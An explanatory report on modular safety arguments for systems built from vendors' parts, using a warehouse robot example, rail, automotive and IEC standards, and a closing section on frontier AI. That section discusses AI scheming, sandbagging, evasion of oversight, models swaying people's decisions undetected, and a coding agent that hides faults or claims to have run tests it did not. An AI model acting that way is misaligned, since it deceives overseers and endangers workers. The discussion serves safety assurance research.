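### When does a vendor's guarantee count?

The claim about p and q is a conditional promise, and computer scientists have a precise rule for combining such promises. In *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013), the basic statement has the form ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩. It means that whenever component M is part of a system in which assumption A holds, property P holds too. The simplest rule for two components has two premises and a conclusion:

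1. ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩: the first component ensures P, provided that A holds.
2. ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩: the second component ensures A without any assumption.
3. Therefore ⟨true⟩ M₁ ∥ M₂ ⟨P⟩: the two components running together ensure P.

Under the assume-guarantee rule, vendor A's guarantee counts towards the safety of the robot system only if another party's guarantee, or a fact about the environment that somebody has checked, makes its assumptions true.

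Without the second premise, even a correct proof may be useless. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025) includes a proof that a simple program, a "resource manager", satisfies a safety property if no resource manager ever aborts. The paper makes this assumption only for demonstration, and the proof doesn't apply to systems whose resource managers do abort.

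The guarantee must also be at least as strong as the assumption it supports. Suppose the integrator's software needs an alarm within 0.2 seconds of the lidar picture freezing. A guarantee from vendor B of an alarm within 0.1 seconds is strong enough. If vendor B guarantees only 0.5 seconds, the robot could travel a further 45 centimetres at full speed before it began to brake, and the integrator's stopping distance would be wrong.

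### When two modules support each other

The simplest rule does not support circular reasoning, because the second component has to ensure A without relying on the first. But real modules often depend on each other, and a circular dependency among them is easy to miss.

Suppose the two detectors share a computer. Vendor A guarantees that its software finishes on time if vendor B's does, and vendor B guarantees that its software finishes on time if vendor A's does. An integrator who lists assumptions and guarantees will find that each assumption has a matching guarantee. But both guarantees would also hold if both programs always finished late, because neither vendor has guaranteed anything for that case. Each claim is supported only by the other, so there is no evidence that either program finishes on time.

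The integrator can break the circle with outside support, such as a scheduler that reserves processing time for each program. It can also argue cycle by cycle. If both programs finish on time in the first cycle, and each finishes on time whenever the other did in the previous cycle, then both always finish on time. The cycle-by-cycle argument works only if somebody has evidence for the first cycle and the vendors' promises have that form.

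Two organisations' arguments can depend on each other without being circular. For example, the integrator may rely on vendor B to detect people while vendor B relies on the integrator for a steady power supply. Kelly points out that such references can concern separate branches of the argument, and the GSN standard permits them as long as they do not create a circle. A diagram of whole modules may not show whether the support is circular, because it combines all the links between two modules into one line. To find out, the integrator has to trace individual claims until each one ends in evidence.

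### The claim that neither vendor makes

In Kelly's example with functions A, B and C, independence had a module of its own. The warehouse robot needs one too, because two miss rates of 1 in 1,000 multiply to one in a million only if the misses are independent. An invented calculation shows how the result depends on the share of misses with a common cause. A demand is an occasion on which the sensors need to detect a person. Suppose that 5% of each sensor's misses have a cause that defeats both sensors at once, such as dark clothing. These shared misses occur at a rate of 0.05 × 0.001, or 5 in 100,000. The other 95% still coincide occasionally by chance:

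0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.000051

Even though only a small fraction of the misses are shared, both sensors now miss the same person about 5 times in 100,000, some fifty times as often as if the misses were independent.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Rate at which both sensors miss | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1 in 100,000 | 1 time |
| 1% | 1.1 in 100,000 | 11 times |
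| 5% | 5.1 in 100,000 | 51 times |
| 10% | 10.1 in 100,000 | 101 times |

The integrator promised a combined miss rate of at most 1 in 100,000 for its detection module, so its claim is false if the sensors share even 1% of their misses. Better components would hardly lower the rate. If vendor A halved the misses its system does not share with the lidar, the combined rate in the 5% case would fall by less than 1%.

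Neither vendor's module contains the claim that the misses are independent. An integrator who matched every claim and checked every citation could still overlook it, because no vendor's interface would list it as missing. The argument depends on this claim only once the integrator multiplies the two miss rates, so the integrator must justify it.

To be 95% confident from direct testing that both sensors miss the same person at most once in 100,000 demands, the integrator would need about 300,000 demands without a double miss. It would be faster to take 300 situations in which the vision system missed somebody and stage them in front of the lidar. If the lidar detected the person every time, the integrator could be 95% confident that the lidar misses at most 1% of the people the vision system misses. Since the vision system misses 1 person in 1,000, both would then miss at most 1 in 100,000.

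This shortcut depends on how closely the staged scenes resemble the vision system's misses in the warehouse. A mannequin in a clean test hall would not reveal a failure caused by dust on both lenses. The shortcut also requires vendor A to hand over a collection of its product's failures, which is why item 6 in the interface matters.

### DNV's contracts for an autonomous ferry

DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, has applied these ideas to a passenger ferry that steers itself. Its engineers first tried to write a single argument for safe navigation. McGeorge and Glomsrud (2025), in *A modular risk concept for complex systems*, report that this was not practically possible because the argument needed too many claims with too many dependencies between them, and the responsible parties did not necessarily want to disclose all their details to each other.

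DNV instead uses "contract-based design", a method from software engineering. Unlike an argument contract, a contract here is a component's guarantee together with the assumptions under which it holds. *Modular assurance of an Autonomous Ferry using Contract-Based Design and Simulation-based Verification* (Glomsrud, Kemna and colleagues, 2024) works out the contract for the ferry's motion planner. The contract guarantees that the planner will choose the next position and speed so that the ferry stays in a safe state. It contains four assumptions, each with a matching guarantee.

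| What the planner needs | Who or what guarantees it |
|---|---|
| A valid route and minimum safe distance | The party responsible for the ferry |
| Sufficiently accurate data on obstacles | The situational awareness system |
| Sufficiently accurate data on the ferry's own movement | The situational awareness system |
| Sufficiently accurate movement to the chosen position | The positioning system |

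The engineers used a hazard analysis based on Leveson's work to find the planner's assumptions, rather than relying on its designers to remember them. The analysis starts with the ways the planner's commands could be unsafe, such as a missing command, too high a speed or the wrong heading. The engineers then asked what could cause each error. When the cause was poor data about an obstacle, they added an assumption to the planner's contract and a guarantee to the situational awareness system's contract. This reduces the main weakness of Kelly's interface, which is that authors list only the needs they have noticed.

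McGeorge and Glomsrud (2024), in *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles*, give each component its own module and use another module for each connection. Those writing the system's module state what they assume without mentioning the supplier's guarantee directly, and someone argues in the connecting module that the guarantee meets that assumption. Experts on each component can then write their modules without learning the theory of contracts.

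McGeorge and Glomsrud ask a different question about each of the two kinds of module. For a component, they ask whether the guarantee could fail even if all its assumptions were true. For a join, they ask whether the supplier's guarantee could be true while the assumption that depends on it was false. If so, the parties have to negotiate. The supplier can improve its component, or the buyer can assume less, which will probably require changes elsewhere in the system.

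The ferry study is better at showing how to find assumptions than how to support them. Glomsrud and colleagues describe the procedure for checking joins but do not work through it for the ferry, and they leave many assumptions about the environment for later analysis. They also describe using contracts to plan simulation tests as ongoing research. The study does not yet show that the joined argument for the whole ferry is sound.

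### Does emergent behaviour defeat a modular argument?

Safety is an emergent property, which means it belongs to a system as a whole and comes from the way its parts interact. A critic can therefore object that no collection of arguments about parts will establish it. Kelly quotes a British defence standard, 00-55, according to which "it is impossible to present safety arguments about software in isolation". Conmy and Bate likewise give emergence as the reason component-based methods, common in ordinary software, had made little progress in safety-critical systems.

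In his 2001 report, Kelly argues that a modular safety case can deal with the behaviour of the whole, and calls the opposite view a "misconception". He requires the case to deal with interactions, and does this by giving them separate modules that don't correspond to any single component, such as the module on independence.

DNV's engineers accept much of the critics' premise. DNV holds that interactions between components, and between the system and its surroundings, determine whether the system remains safe. McGeorge and Glomsrud illustrate this with robotaxis that have obstructed emergency services. A robotaxi can protect its passengers and nearby road users while blocking an ambulance, and an argument about the car alone would leave out the waiting patient. McGeorge and Glomsrud would impose a constraint from a higher level, so that the robotaxi's contract also guarantees that it will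 stay out of emergency lanes.

The same could happen in the warehouse. If a fire alarm sounds and ten robots stop at once, each has done what its integrator promised, but together they may block the way to the exit. Somebody has to write a module for the whole site that requires the robots to leave that route clear.

The disagreement is therefore about whether engineers will find the interactions that matter. The theory of contracts cannot settle this because, according to McGeorge and Glomsrud, it provides no insight into how a system behaves, and experts must judge whether the contracts are complete. If nobody thinks of an interaction, no contract will include it, and the rest of the argument can still be free of logical errors. This is a serious limit, but an author who writes one undivided argument can overlook the same interaction. None of these papers tests which approach misses more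 interactions.

Dividing the work may still make some interactions harder to find, because fewer people see the whole system. *Integrating Safety into System Engineering*, a chapter of Leveson's book, stresses that when hundreds or thousands of engineers design a system, communication is critical for any emergent property. A vendor that sees only its own interface is unlikely to think of a blocked fire exit. The integrator and the operator have to look for such problems together, and they need enough information from the vendors to find them.

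Kelly cautions in a footnote that how far engineers can reason about parts separately depends heavily on how much independence and partitioning they can assure in the actual system. If the warehouse integrator cannot support the claim that the two sensors fail independently, it should not multiply the vendors' figures. It can instead treat the sensors as one component, test them together on the robot, and claim only the rate of double misses that those tests support.

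## What must a vendor hand over when it does not know how its part will be used?

The integrator can test the two sensors together because it has both on a robot. Vendor A had to write its claims before it knew about this robot or this warehouse. Vendor A cannot list the hazards of every machine that might carry its camera, but to argue that the robot detects people, the integrator needs some information about how the vision system performs and when it fails.

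Kelly describes how some vendors of real-time operating systems, which schedule programs to meet deadlines, dealt with this problem by selling "certification packs", usually at extra cost. A pack contained raw evidence, often about the development process, and the customer had to work out what it proved. Kelly compares this to a builder who delivers the materials and asks the buyer to build the house.

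Many customers wanted a partial safety case instead. The vendor guesses which claims most customers will need, such as that one program cannot interfere with another's memory, and assembles the arguments and evidence for them as far as is practicable. This is a component safety case, a safety case for a part alone that others can build into theirs. The customer then completes the argument for a particular system. The value of a component safety case depends on how well the vendor guessed. Vendor A expected customers to need detection at 6 metres, which is enough for a robot that stops within 2 metres but not for a truck that needs 10.

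### Three standards for parts with unknown uses

The main standards for rail signalling, road vehicles and industrial equipment all let a vendor write a safety argument for a part before it has a customer, but they differ in what the vendor claims.

| Standard | What the vendor claims | What the vendor assumes | What the integrator must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 50129 (rail signalling) | The product is safe in a variety of applications | How and where railways will use the product | This installation meets the product's conditions and is safe at this location |
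| ISO 26262 (road vehicles) | The part meets safety requirements that the vendor derived for an imagined vehicle | The imagined vehicle's hazards, interfaces and protective mechanisms | The real vehicle matches the imagined one, or the differences do not matter |
| IEC 61508 (electronic safety functions in general) | The part has certain properties if the customer follows its safety manual | The uses and limits in the manual | The complete safety function is dependable enough |

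### Rail: the product, the application and the place

The current edition of EN 50129 appeared in May 2026. According to BSI's *BS EN 50129:2026* (2026), the British version of the 2018 edition stays in force alongside it until 31 May 2029. The new edition adds material on cybersecurity, software tools and testing, and keeps the division between generic and specific safety cases.

Abbott Risk Consulting's *international Engineering Safety Management Good Practice Handbook Volume 2* (2022) describes the three types of safety case. A generic product safety case covers a product wherever a railway might use it. It relies on assumptions about the application and may omit some matters, and whoever applies the product must deal with both. A generic application safety case covers the product in one class of applications, and generally makes more assumptions but has fewer omissions. A specific application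 safety case covers one application at one location, including the physical installation.

The types can build on one another. A safety case for re-signalling a line may refer to a generic application case for using a points machine (the device that moves the rails at a junction) in a particular type of junction. That case may in turn refer to a generic product case for the machine itself. For the robot, vendor A would write the product case, the integrator might write an application case for pallet robots in indoor aisles, and somebody would still have to write the case for this warehouse.

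Each specific application needs its own safety case. EN 50129 is meant to help one railway accept what another has already accepted, but BSI notes that this applies to generic products and applications, not to specific applications. Ireland's rail regulator, CRR, allows projects to submit generic cases in support, but only the application-specific case can lead to acceptance.

Rail engineers call conditions of use "safety-related application conditions". Abbott Risk Consulting advises a vendor to consider first whether a design change could remove a condition. If the condition stays, the vendor should pass it to somebody who can comply with it, and treat it as open until that person confirms that they understand it and accept responsibility. The customer should treat the condition as one of its own safety requirements. If the customer cannot meet the condition, it has to work out how the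 risk changes and reduce any unacceptable risk.

The 2026 edition has a clause on managing these conditions and an example template for recording them, as the contents list in ÚNMS SR's *STN EN 50129* (2026), the Slovak version, shows. A template cannot prevent vague wording such as "Use only in adequate lighting", which might protect vendor A in a dispute but gives the operator nothing to measure.

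### Cars: a part for an imagined vehicle

Makers of car components often did not know how a carmaker would use a part or what it would have to work with, according to Electronic Specifier's *Components taken out of context*. To address this, ISO 26262 allows for a "safety element out of context", a part that a vendor develops without a specific vehicle system in mind. Many component makers were highly critical of the idea at first, but most now produce the extensive documentation it requires.

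A vendor that does not know how its part will be used assumes a vehicle with certain hazards, derives safety requirements for the part and tests the part against them. Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026) lists what the vendor supplies, including the assumptions, the requirements, the safety analyses and a safety manual on how to integrate, configure and test the part. In one such manual, the chipmaker Microchip tells integrators that they must fulfil all the listed assumptions of use. Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions* adds that they must also verify them. If the part were assumed to operate in bright light, for example, the integrator would have to measure the light as well as install bright lamps.

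The real vehicle may differ from the one the vendor assumed. Suppose a vendor assumes that a car can tolerate a faulty steering sensor for 100 milliseconds, and designs the sensor to report faults within 80 milliseconds. In a car that can tolerate only 50 milliseconds, the sensor would meet its specification and still report the fault too late.

One set of assumptions may also suit too few customers. Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues (2016), in *A Method to Generate Reusable Safety Case Argument-Fragments from Compositional Safety Analysis*, separate "strong" assumptions, which every customer must satisfy, from "weak" ones, which apply only to particular guarantees. A strong assumption might be the minimum memory that a program needs, while a weak one might concern its timing on a particular computer. They tried their method on a component developed in isolation and then reused in a wheel loader.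 Vendor A could use weak assumptions to guarantee at most 1 miss in 1,000 at 200 lux and at most 1 in 200 at 100 lux. An integrator with a dim warehouse could then use the 100 lux figure, where it would otherwise have no guarantee.

A vendor can also make the more modest claim that its software is "implicitly safe", a category in the *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, a German industry association. Such software performs no specific safety function, but it has dependable timing and copes with bad inputs under the conditions in its safety manual. This claim would be useful for any program that shares a computer with the robot's detectors.

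The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 is still current. ISO has sent its members a draft replacement for the part on software, but the new guidance part, which covers elements out of context, was still a working draft in March 2026, according to ISO.

### General industry: the safety manual

IEC 61508, the general standard to which the rail standards correspond, requires the vendor to supply a safety manual with each "compliant item", its term for a part with documented compliance. The draft third edition (IEC, 2025) includes a mandatory annex on what the manual must add for software.

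Like EN 50129, the standard grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL). A vendor can state a part's "systematic capability", which reflects how well its development guarded against design faults. But according to the draft scope published by BSI, the standard gives no final SIL for only part of a safety function. The robot's safety function includes detecting the person, deciding to stop and applying the brakes, so a camera advertised as "SIL 2" does not make the emergency stop SIL 2. IEC lists a clearer distinction between systematic capability and SIL among the changes in the third edition, which suggests that vendors and buyers confuse the two, or at least that the drafters thought they might. The published edition dates from 2010, and voting on the first part of its replacement was due to close on 13 November 2026.

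Trained models fit these levels badly. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, note that a SIL 4 function may fail on only 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 demands. They put the error rate of models for common classification tasks at between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000, even after developers have applied many of the usual precautions. The standard's tables of recommended software measures were also written for conventional programming. Vendor A would do better to state its miss rate and argue from its own evidence than to claim a level.

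### When suppliers follow different standards

An integrator with several vendors may receive arguments written to several of these standards. *A Framework for Determining the Sufficiency of Software Safety Assurance*, by Hawkins and Kelly, describes a framework for a large defence project in this position. On earlier projects of this type, integrators often had to do a lot of expensive extra work. Suppliers had different ideas of what was acceptable, and some claimed to have developed "safe software" without demonstrating it. Suppliers also did not understand how their software could contribute to the hazards of the whole platform.

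The framework therefore begins with information from the integrator, which tells each supplier how its software could contribute to each hazard. The integrator also rates each contribution as critical, high, medium or low. The supplier then has to show five things:

1. The safety requirements deal with those contributions.
2. The software meets the requirements.
3. The requirements remain correct as engineers divide the design into smaller parts and write the code.
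4. The supplier has looked for hazardous failures and dealt with them.
5. Development has not introduced dangerous errors, such as division by zero.

These principles apply at every rating, but a higher rating calls for more confidence. A supplier can follow IEC 61508 or an aviation guideline if it explains how its work addresses each principle and produces any missing evidence.

For the critical rating, Hawkins and Kelly ask for "absolute assurance" that the software will always meet its safety requirements. This is hard to reconcile with their own observation that tests may not trigger every output and past use may come from a different environment. The ratings also account for backup from other equipment, so the robot's integrator might give the vision system a lower rating because the lidar backs it up. The lower rating would be justified only if the two sensors seldom miss the same person.

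The framework works best when the supplier has a customer before it finishes its argument. Vendor A had no customer at that point, so the integrator has to compare the robot's requirements with what vendor A has already written.

### A statement for the robot's vision system

Adler and Klaes give each party a different top claim. A supplier claims that its component has certain safety properties, a manufacturer claims that the system is acceptably safe for its intended use, and an operating company claims that the system is acceptably safe in its actual use. Vendor A's statement should therefore cover only the vision system. An invented version might read as follows.

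| Part of the statement | Vendor A's entry |
|---|---|
| Product | Vision system, software release 4.2, with the supplied camera |
| Claim | The system misses at most 1 person in 1,000 within 6 metres |
| Conditions of use | At least 200 lux at floor level; camera 0.8 to 1.2 metres above the floor with a clear view; lens cleaned every shift; clothing that leaves the outline of the head and shoulders visible |
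| Known failure modes | More misses when people crouch or stand in front of a bright doorway; no detection for 4 seconds after a restart |
| Evidence | 45 misses in 60,000 recorded encounters, none of them used in training; recordings of all 45 |
| Exclusions | Outdoor use; people riding on vehicles; any claim about the lidar or the safety of the robot |
| Endorsed by | Vendor A's head of product safety, for release 4.2 only |

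Vendor A counted 45 misses in 60,000 encounters, or 0.75 per 1,000, which is better than the claimed limit of 1 per 1,000. It needs that margin because another 60,000 encounters might go less well by chance. With this result, Vendor A can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 per 1,000 for people and scenes like those it recorded.

The known failure modes are consistent with the claim. The 1 in 1,000 is an average, and the system misses some people more often, including those who crouch. An integrator that knows this can test the lidar on crouching people. For the 4 seconds after a restart, however, the system detects nobody at all, so the integrator has to keep the robot still during that time.

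### The condition that the warehouse breaks

The operator checks the lamps, which give 240 lux, and arranges for staff to clean the lens. But staff from the warehouse's cold store cross the main aisle on their way to the canteen, wearing padded suits with hoods that hide the outline of the head and shoulders.

A manufacturer might have to restrict what workers wear as a condition of using its part. Adler and Klaes give the example of an infrared camera that detects workers by their body heat, which works only if the heat is detectable through their clothing.

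Suppose the integrator tests the vision system on people in the suits and finds that it misses 1 in 10. If they account for 2% of encounters in the aisle, the overall miss rate is:

0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.1 ≈ 0.003

This is three times the rate in vendor A's claim. The claim is still true, because it covers only people whose outline is visible, but the integrator can no longer use its rate for this aisle.

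The lidar may still detect people wearing the suits. If it misses 1 in 1,000 of them, independently of the vision system, both sensors miss a cold-store worker once in 10,000 encounters. Since these encounters are rare, they add only 0.2 in 100,000 to the average for the aisle, and the integrator might still meet its promise of at most 1 double miss in 100,000. An integrator that looked only at the average would not notice that cold-store workers faced ten times the promised rate.

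The operator could tell staff to lower their hoods in the aisle, but some will forget, so giving them another route to the canteen would be more dependable. Vendor A could instead train and test its system on the suits and issue a new statement, or the integrator could keep robots out of the aisle during breaks. Any of these could work, but somebody first has to notice the suits. The operator is best placed to notice them, but it needs to have read the condition.

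### What if vendor A keeps its evidence secret?

Vendor A may refuse to hand over its 45 recordings, since they would show competitors its weaknesses and might show the inside of other customers' buildings. It could instead let an independent assessor see them in private. Product certification already works much like this. Schneider Electric describes a process in which a manufacturer submits its safety evidence to an outside certifier and potential customers receive a certificate. In rail, contracts normally require outside assessors to keep their clients' secrets, according to Abbott Risk Consulting.

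With private access, the assessor can do much of the checking that the integrator would otherwise do. It can confirm that the 60,000 encounters exist, that vendor A did not train on them and that nobody removed unfavourable results. It can also repeat part of the analysis.

An assessor's certificate cannot replace the conditions of use or the known failure modes. An assessor who has never visited the warehouse will not know about the padded suits, and if the certificate leaves out the condition on clothing, the operator has no reason to mention them. The integrator also needs to know which release the assessor examined and what the assessor was asked to determine. On the Cambrian line, Lloyd's Register Rail relied on a French railway's review of a different document, done for a different purpose.

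The integrator also wanted to use the recordings to find out whether the lidar misses the same people. The assessor could stage the recorded scenes in front of vendor B's detector and report only how many people it missed. If it missed nobody in 45 scenes, the integrator could be 95% confident only that the lidar misses fewer than about 1 in 15 such people, so vendor A would have to find more failures. Under private access, the integrator also cannot go back to the recordings itself if it later changes the lidar or learns about the suits, so it gets answers only to the questions that somebody has thought to ask the assessor.

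Vendor A can reasonably keep secret how it built and trained the system. If it also hides the circumstances in which the system fails, the integrator should not accept its claim, whatever certificate comes with it.

### Open-source parts

Anyone can inspect open-source code, but there may be no vendor to endorse a claim about it. Suppose the integrator uses an open-source library to combine the two sensors' detections and track people. The volunteers who wrote the library have never heard of the robot.

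The draft text of CENELEC's rail standard, *EN 50129:2026* (2026), defines a "pre-existing item" as one not developed specifically for the current project, and the standard extends to off-the-shelf items that a railway buys for a safety-related system. Hawkins and Kelly likewise hold existing software to the same criteria as new software. If no vendor will write the component safety case, the integrator has to write it, or pay another company to write it and endorse a particular version.

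The library's popularity is weak evidence of its safety, because download counts don't show how long it ran, under what conditions, or whether users noticed and reported failures. To be 95% confident that it causes less than one dangerous failure per million hours, the integrator would need about 3 million hours of comparable use with no such failure, and would need to know that users had noticed and reported any that occurred.

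It may be easier to make the robot depend less on the library. If either sensor can stop the robot directly, the library can still plan smoother routes around people, but the integrator needs to show only that the library cannot block or delay the stop signal. This is a much smaller claim than that the library tracks everyone correctly.

Open-source software also keeps changing. In *Developing and Maintaining the Assurance of Software with Open-Source Components*, Karsai proposes that engineers maintain the safety argument continuously alongside the code. The proposed tools record the links from each requirement, through the software and its tests, to the claim they support, so engineers can trace which claims a change affects. The integrator should therefore endorse its claim only for a specific release of the library. If an engineer installs the next release without checking those links,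 the robot will run code that nobody has endorsed.

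## Can AI model developers supply safety arguments that their customers can use?

Developers of the most capable AI models, often called frontier models, sell them to other companies for use in products. A customer might build a model into a chatbot, a recruitment tool or the software its engineers use to write code. The developer knows how it trained and tested the model, while the customer knows what job the model will do and who could get hurt. Knowledge is split in much the same way between vendor A and the robot's integrator, but vendor A at least knows that its customers want to detect people.

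### What did Google DeepMind claim?

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It dealt with "scheming", in which an AI covertly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. A team of outside specialists set out the argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). The top claim was that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, and it rested on two others:

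1. To cause severe harm by scheming, an AI needs the stealth of a highly skilled human and at least a basic awareness of its situation, such as how people monitor it.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro does not have the stealth or the awareness required.

DeepMind supported the first claim with published research and its own threat analysis. It supported the second by testing the model on tasks that stood in for real scheming. If severe harm needs both abilities, the absence of either would be enough to rule it out.

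Specialists call this an "inability" argument. The alternatives are a "control" argument, that safeguards would prevent harm even if the model tried to cause it, and an "alignment" argument, that the model would not try to cause it.

The claim covered "internal deployment", meaning use inside the company. The outside team could not tell whether this included all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, or whether the "model" included the tools and memory that staff might connect to it. It was also unclear whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it as research. DeepMind made no claim about customers' use of the model, so the case could be unhelpful to a customer and still have achieved its purpose.

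### A robot maker tries to reuse the case

In August 2026 Barrett and colleagues reported a trial in which an imaginary customer tried to use DeepMind's argument as a component safety case. The customer, RobotCorp, makes robots that share workspaces with people in places such as car factories and biology laboratories. Its chief executive wants to speed up software development with a coding agent (an AI that writes and changes code) based on Gemini 2.5. RobotCorp already has an adequate safety case for human-written code, so its safety team has to look for new dangers from the agent.

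Four people with backgrounds in safety engineering, decision strategy, autonomous vehicles and philosophy carried out the trial over 12 weeks, supported by a research leader and the developer of the method they were testing. They acted as domain experts, writing the safety argument and the analyses behind it. They also acted as decision-makers, who had to say whether they understood that work well enough to act on it and answer for the result.

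The team first asked whether RobotCorp should deploy Gemini 2.5 for general use throughout the company. It examined DeepMind's case, found serious doubts that it could not resolve, and narrowed the question to a coding agent for product developers only. It then designed controls on the agent, its code and the robots, but had no evidence yet that they would work. So it asked instead whether RobotCorp should keep paying to develop the controls and gather the evidence for a later deployment decision. The head of product development would make this smaller decision.

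RobotCorp therefore got little from the component case. The team kept DeepMind's argument only as additional support and expected to delete it from the next version. Eleven of the 18 defeaters in the team's main list concerned the inability argument.

The trial was a role play, with no real robots, code or customers. Barrett and Bloomfield had also worked on the earlier review of DeepMind's case, so the trial was not an independent check of that review's criticisms. But two of the three obstacles the team reported come from the scope of DeepMind's claim, so any customer would face them.

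### Three obstacles for a customer

DeepMind's claim was about using the model inside Google, where it could assume that oversight existed and worked well, but RobotCorp wanted to use the model elsewhere.

The threshold for harm was also far too high for RobotCorp. DeepMind did not define "severe harm" in the case, so the outside reviewers took it to mean losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties in one incident. RobotCorp's limits were a loss of $10 million, one death or more than one casualty. If a robot crushed one worker because of a fault that the agent had hidden in its code, DeepMind's claim would still be true.

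RobotCorp also needed a figure. It wanted the chance of unacceptable harm to stay below 1 in 10,000 over three months, and allotted a quarter of this, or 1 in 40,000, to scheming. DeepMind had not quantified the risk that remained, so its argument could not show that RobotCorp would meet the target. (RobotCorp's team admitted that it had not derived its own target from anything either.)

Finally, the case contained unresolved defeaters, some of which DeepMind had identified itself. One is that severe harm may not require much stealth. The reviewers point to the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024. Ordinary checks failed to stop the update even though nobody was hiding anything. The accident weakens DeepMind's premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, though it does not prove that a scheming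 AI would succeed.

Other defeaters concern the tests. DeepMind took no measures to detect "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately performs badly, and the tests of situational awareness covered a narrow range of behaviour. The reviewers judged that the results moderately supported the claim that the model did poorly on these tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the relevant abilities in actual use.

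### Why does oversight stay behind when the model is sold?

DeepMind's first claim, that an AI needs great stealth to do severe harm, assumes that staff oversee the AI at least as well as they oversee one another. With weaker oversight, a much less stealthy AI might also do such harm. Barrett and colleagues therefore conclude that DeepMind's "inability" case was a control case. A customer acquires the AI but not the people and procedures that made the claim true at Google. In the notation ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩, the model M has the safety property P if the assumption A holds. Here A is that Google's oversight is in place, and nothing at RobotCorp makes that true.

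As an invented example, suppose that 1 in 10,000 of an agent's contributions contains a harmful change. If the developer's own reviewers catch 99% of these, a harmful change gets through in 1 contribution in a million. If a small robot maker uses the same model and its reviewers catch 80%, one gets through in 1 contribution in 50,000, which is 20 times the rate.

A developer that published only the "1 in a million" figure would mislead the robot maker. The 1 in 10,000 figure would be more useful, because the robot maker could test its own reviewers and combine the two results. The robot maker would also need to know how the developer had measured that figure, since the agent might behave differently with other tools and instructions.

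RobotCorp could not simply copy Google's oversight because, according to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, DeepMind described it only in general terms. It did not state who reviews the AI's work, who can approve it or how quickly somebody can intervene. In one of DeepMind's tests, models also swayed people's decisions 35–56% of the time without detection, which casts doubt on how well such oversight works.

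Safeguards that the developer builds into the product can still apply when a customer uses it. For example, Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes two configurations of one model. Fable 5 is for general use and has additional safeguards that block tasks in high-risk domains such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to a small number of trusted partners. A claim that depends on these safeguards could hold for a customer who uses Fable 5. But a safeguard that blocks dangerous biology tasks would not prevent a subtle mistake in a robot's braking code.

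An inability argument that assumed no oversight would be useful to every customer, but Barrett and colleagues expect such arguments to become unworkable for the most capable models as those models' stealth and awareness improve. An argument that the model is aligned would also be useful to every customer, but they know of no such argument. Customers therefore have to write their own control arguments, and RobotCorp's team still had no evidence for its controls after 12 weeks.

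### What should come with the model?

Barrett and colleagues want AI developers to supply the kind of safety information that vendors of other safety-critical parts already provide. Their examples to follow are the safety manual of IEC 61508, the assumptions of use in ISO 26262 and the application conditions of EN 50129.

The developer should state its conditions of use. For a coding agent, one condition might be that the agent never has access to robots in service.

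The developer should also describe how the model fails, how likely each failure is, and how an attacker or a scheming model might cause harm. Suppose a coding agent sometimes claims to have run a test when it has not. Unless the developer discloses this, the integrator may not find out until a robot fails to stop. An integrator who knows about the problem can take test results directly from the testing software.

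Finally, the developer should publish evaluation results that help customers decide how capable an adversary to plan for, and should identify the configuration it tested. An integrator can test its reviewers by planting faults in code and counting how many they find, but it needs to know how well the model can hide a fault to decide how difficult to make the test. RobotCorp's team assumed that the agent could write code at least as well as the company's best reviewer. This assumption is cautious, but it requires stronger controls than a less capable agent might need.

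Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise safety cases for frontier AI that rely on finding no problems in tests at deployment. They contrast this with aviation, where engineers reduce risks throughout the design of an engine and treat tests as one step among many. By this standard, a model developer should also supply evidence about how it trained the model and dealt with the hazards it found along the way. Feakins and colleagues warn against dividing this history into separate cases, such as one for the first stage of training, because the stages affect one another. A developer can heed this warning by keeping its whole history in one component case, but it cannot include the customer's part of the history, which it does not know.

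### What do customers get in late 2026?

Frontier developers do not currently supply component safety cases, according to Barrett and colleagues. They publish system cards, which report on a model's tests, and usage policies, which set out what customers may not do. The European Union's AI Act also requires them to give some documentation to companies that build on their models. Many developers follow a voluntary Code of Practice that includes a standard form for this documentation. Together these documents cover parts of the list.

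| What the customer needs | What developers provide | What the customer may still have to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions of use | Usage policies; a statement of intended purpose and integration requirements | What it must do for a particular safety claim to hold |
| Characterised failure modes | Overall ratings of risk and misbehaviour; known limitations | How often the model fails at the customer's task, and what triggers the failure |
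| Evaluation results for an identified configuration | Results for named versions of the model | Whether they apply with the customer's own tools, instructions and permissions |

**Conditions of use.** A usage policy differs from conditions of use. A rule against designing weapons, for example, limits what a customer may do but gives a robot maker no guidance on checking braking code. The form in the Code of Practice is closer to conditions of use, because it covers the model's intended purpose, known limitations and requirements for integration. A developer could use it to state proper conditions, but *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) finds that the form largely covers only the limited information that the Act already requires.

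Punzi and colleagues worked with a bank on how to show that a recruitment system built on another company's model complies with the Act. Customers receive only high-level information about the model, its development and the origin of its data. The authorities receive the detailed account of the training, including the reasons for the main design choices and assumptions. If asked how the system calculates a candidate's score, the bank may have little evidence to offer beyond the developer's own summary of the model.

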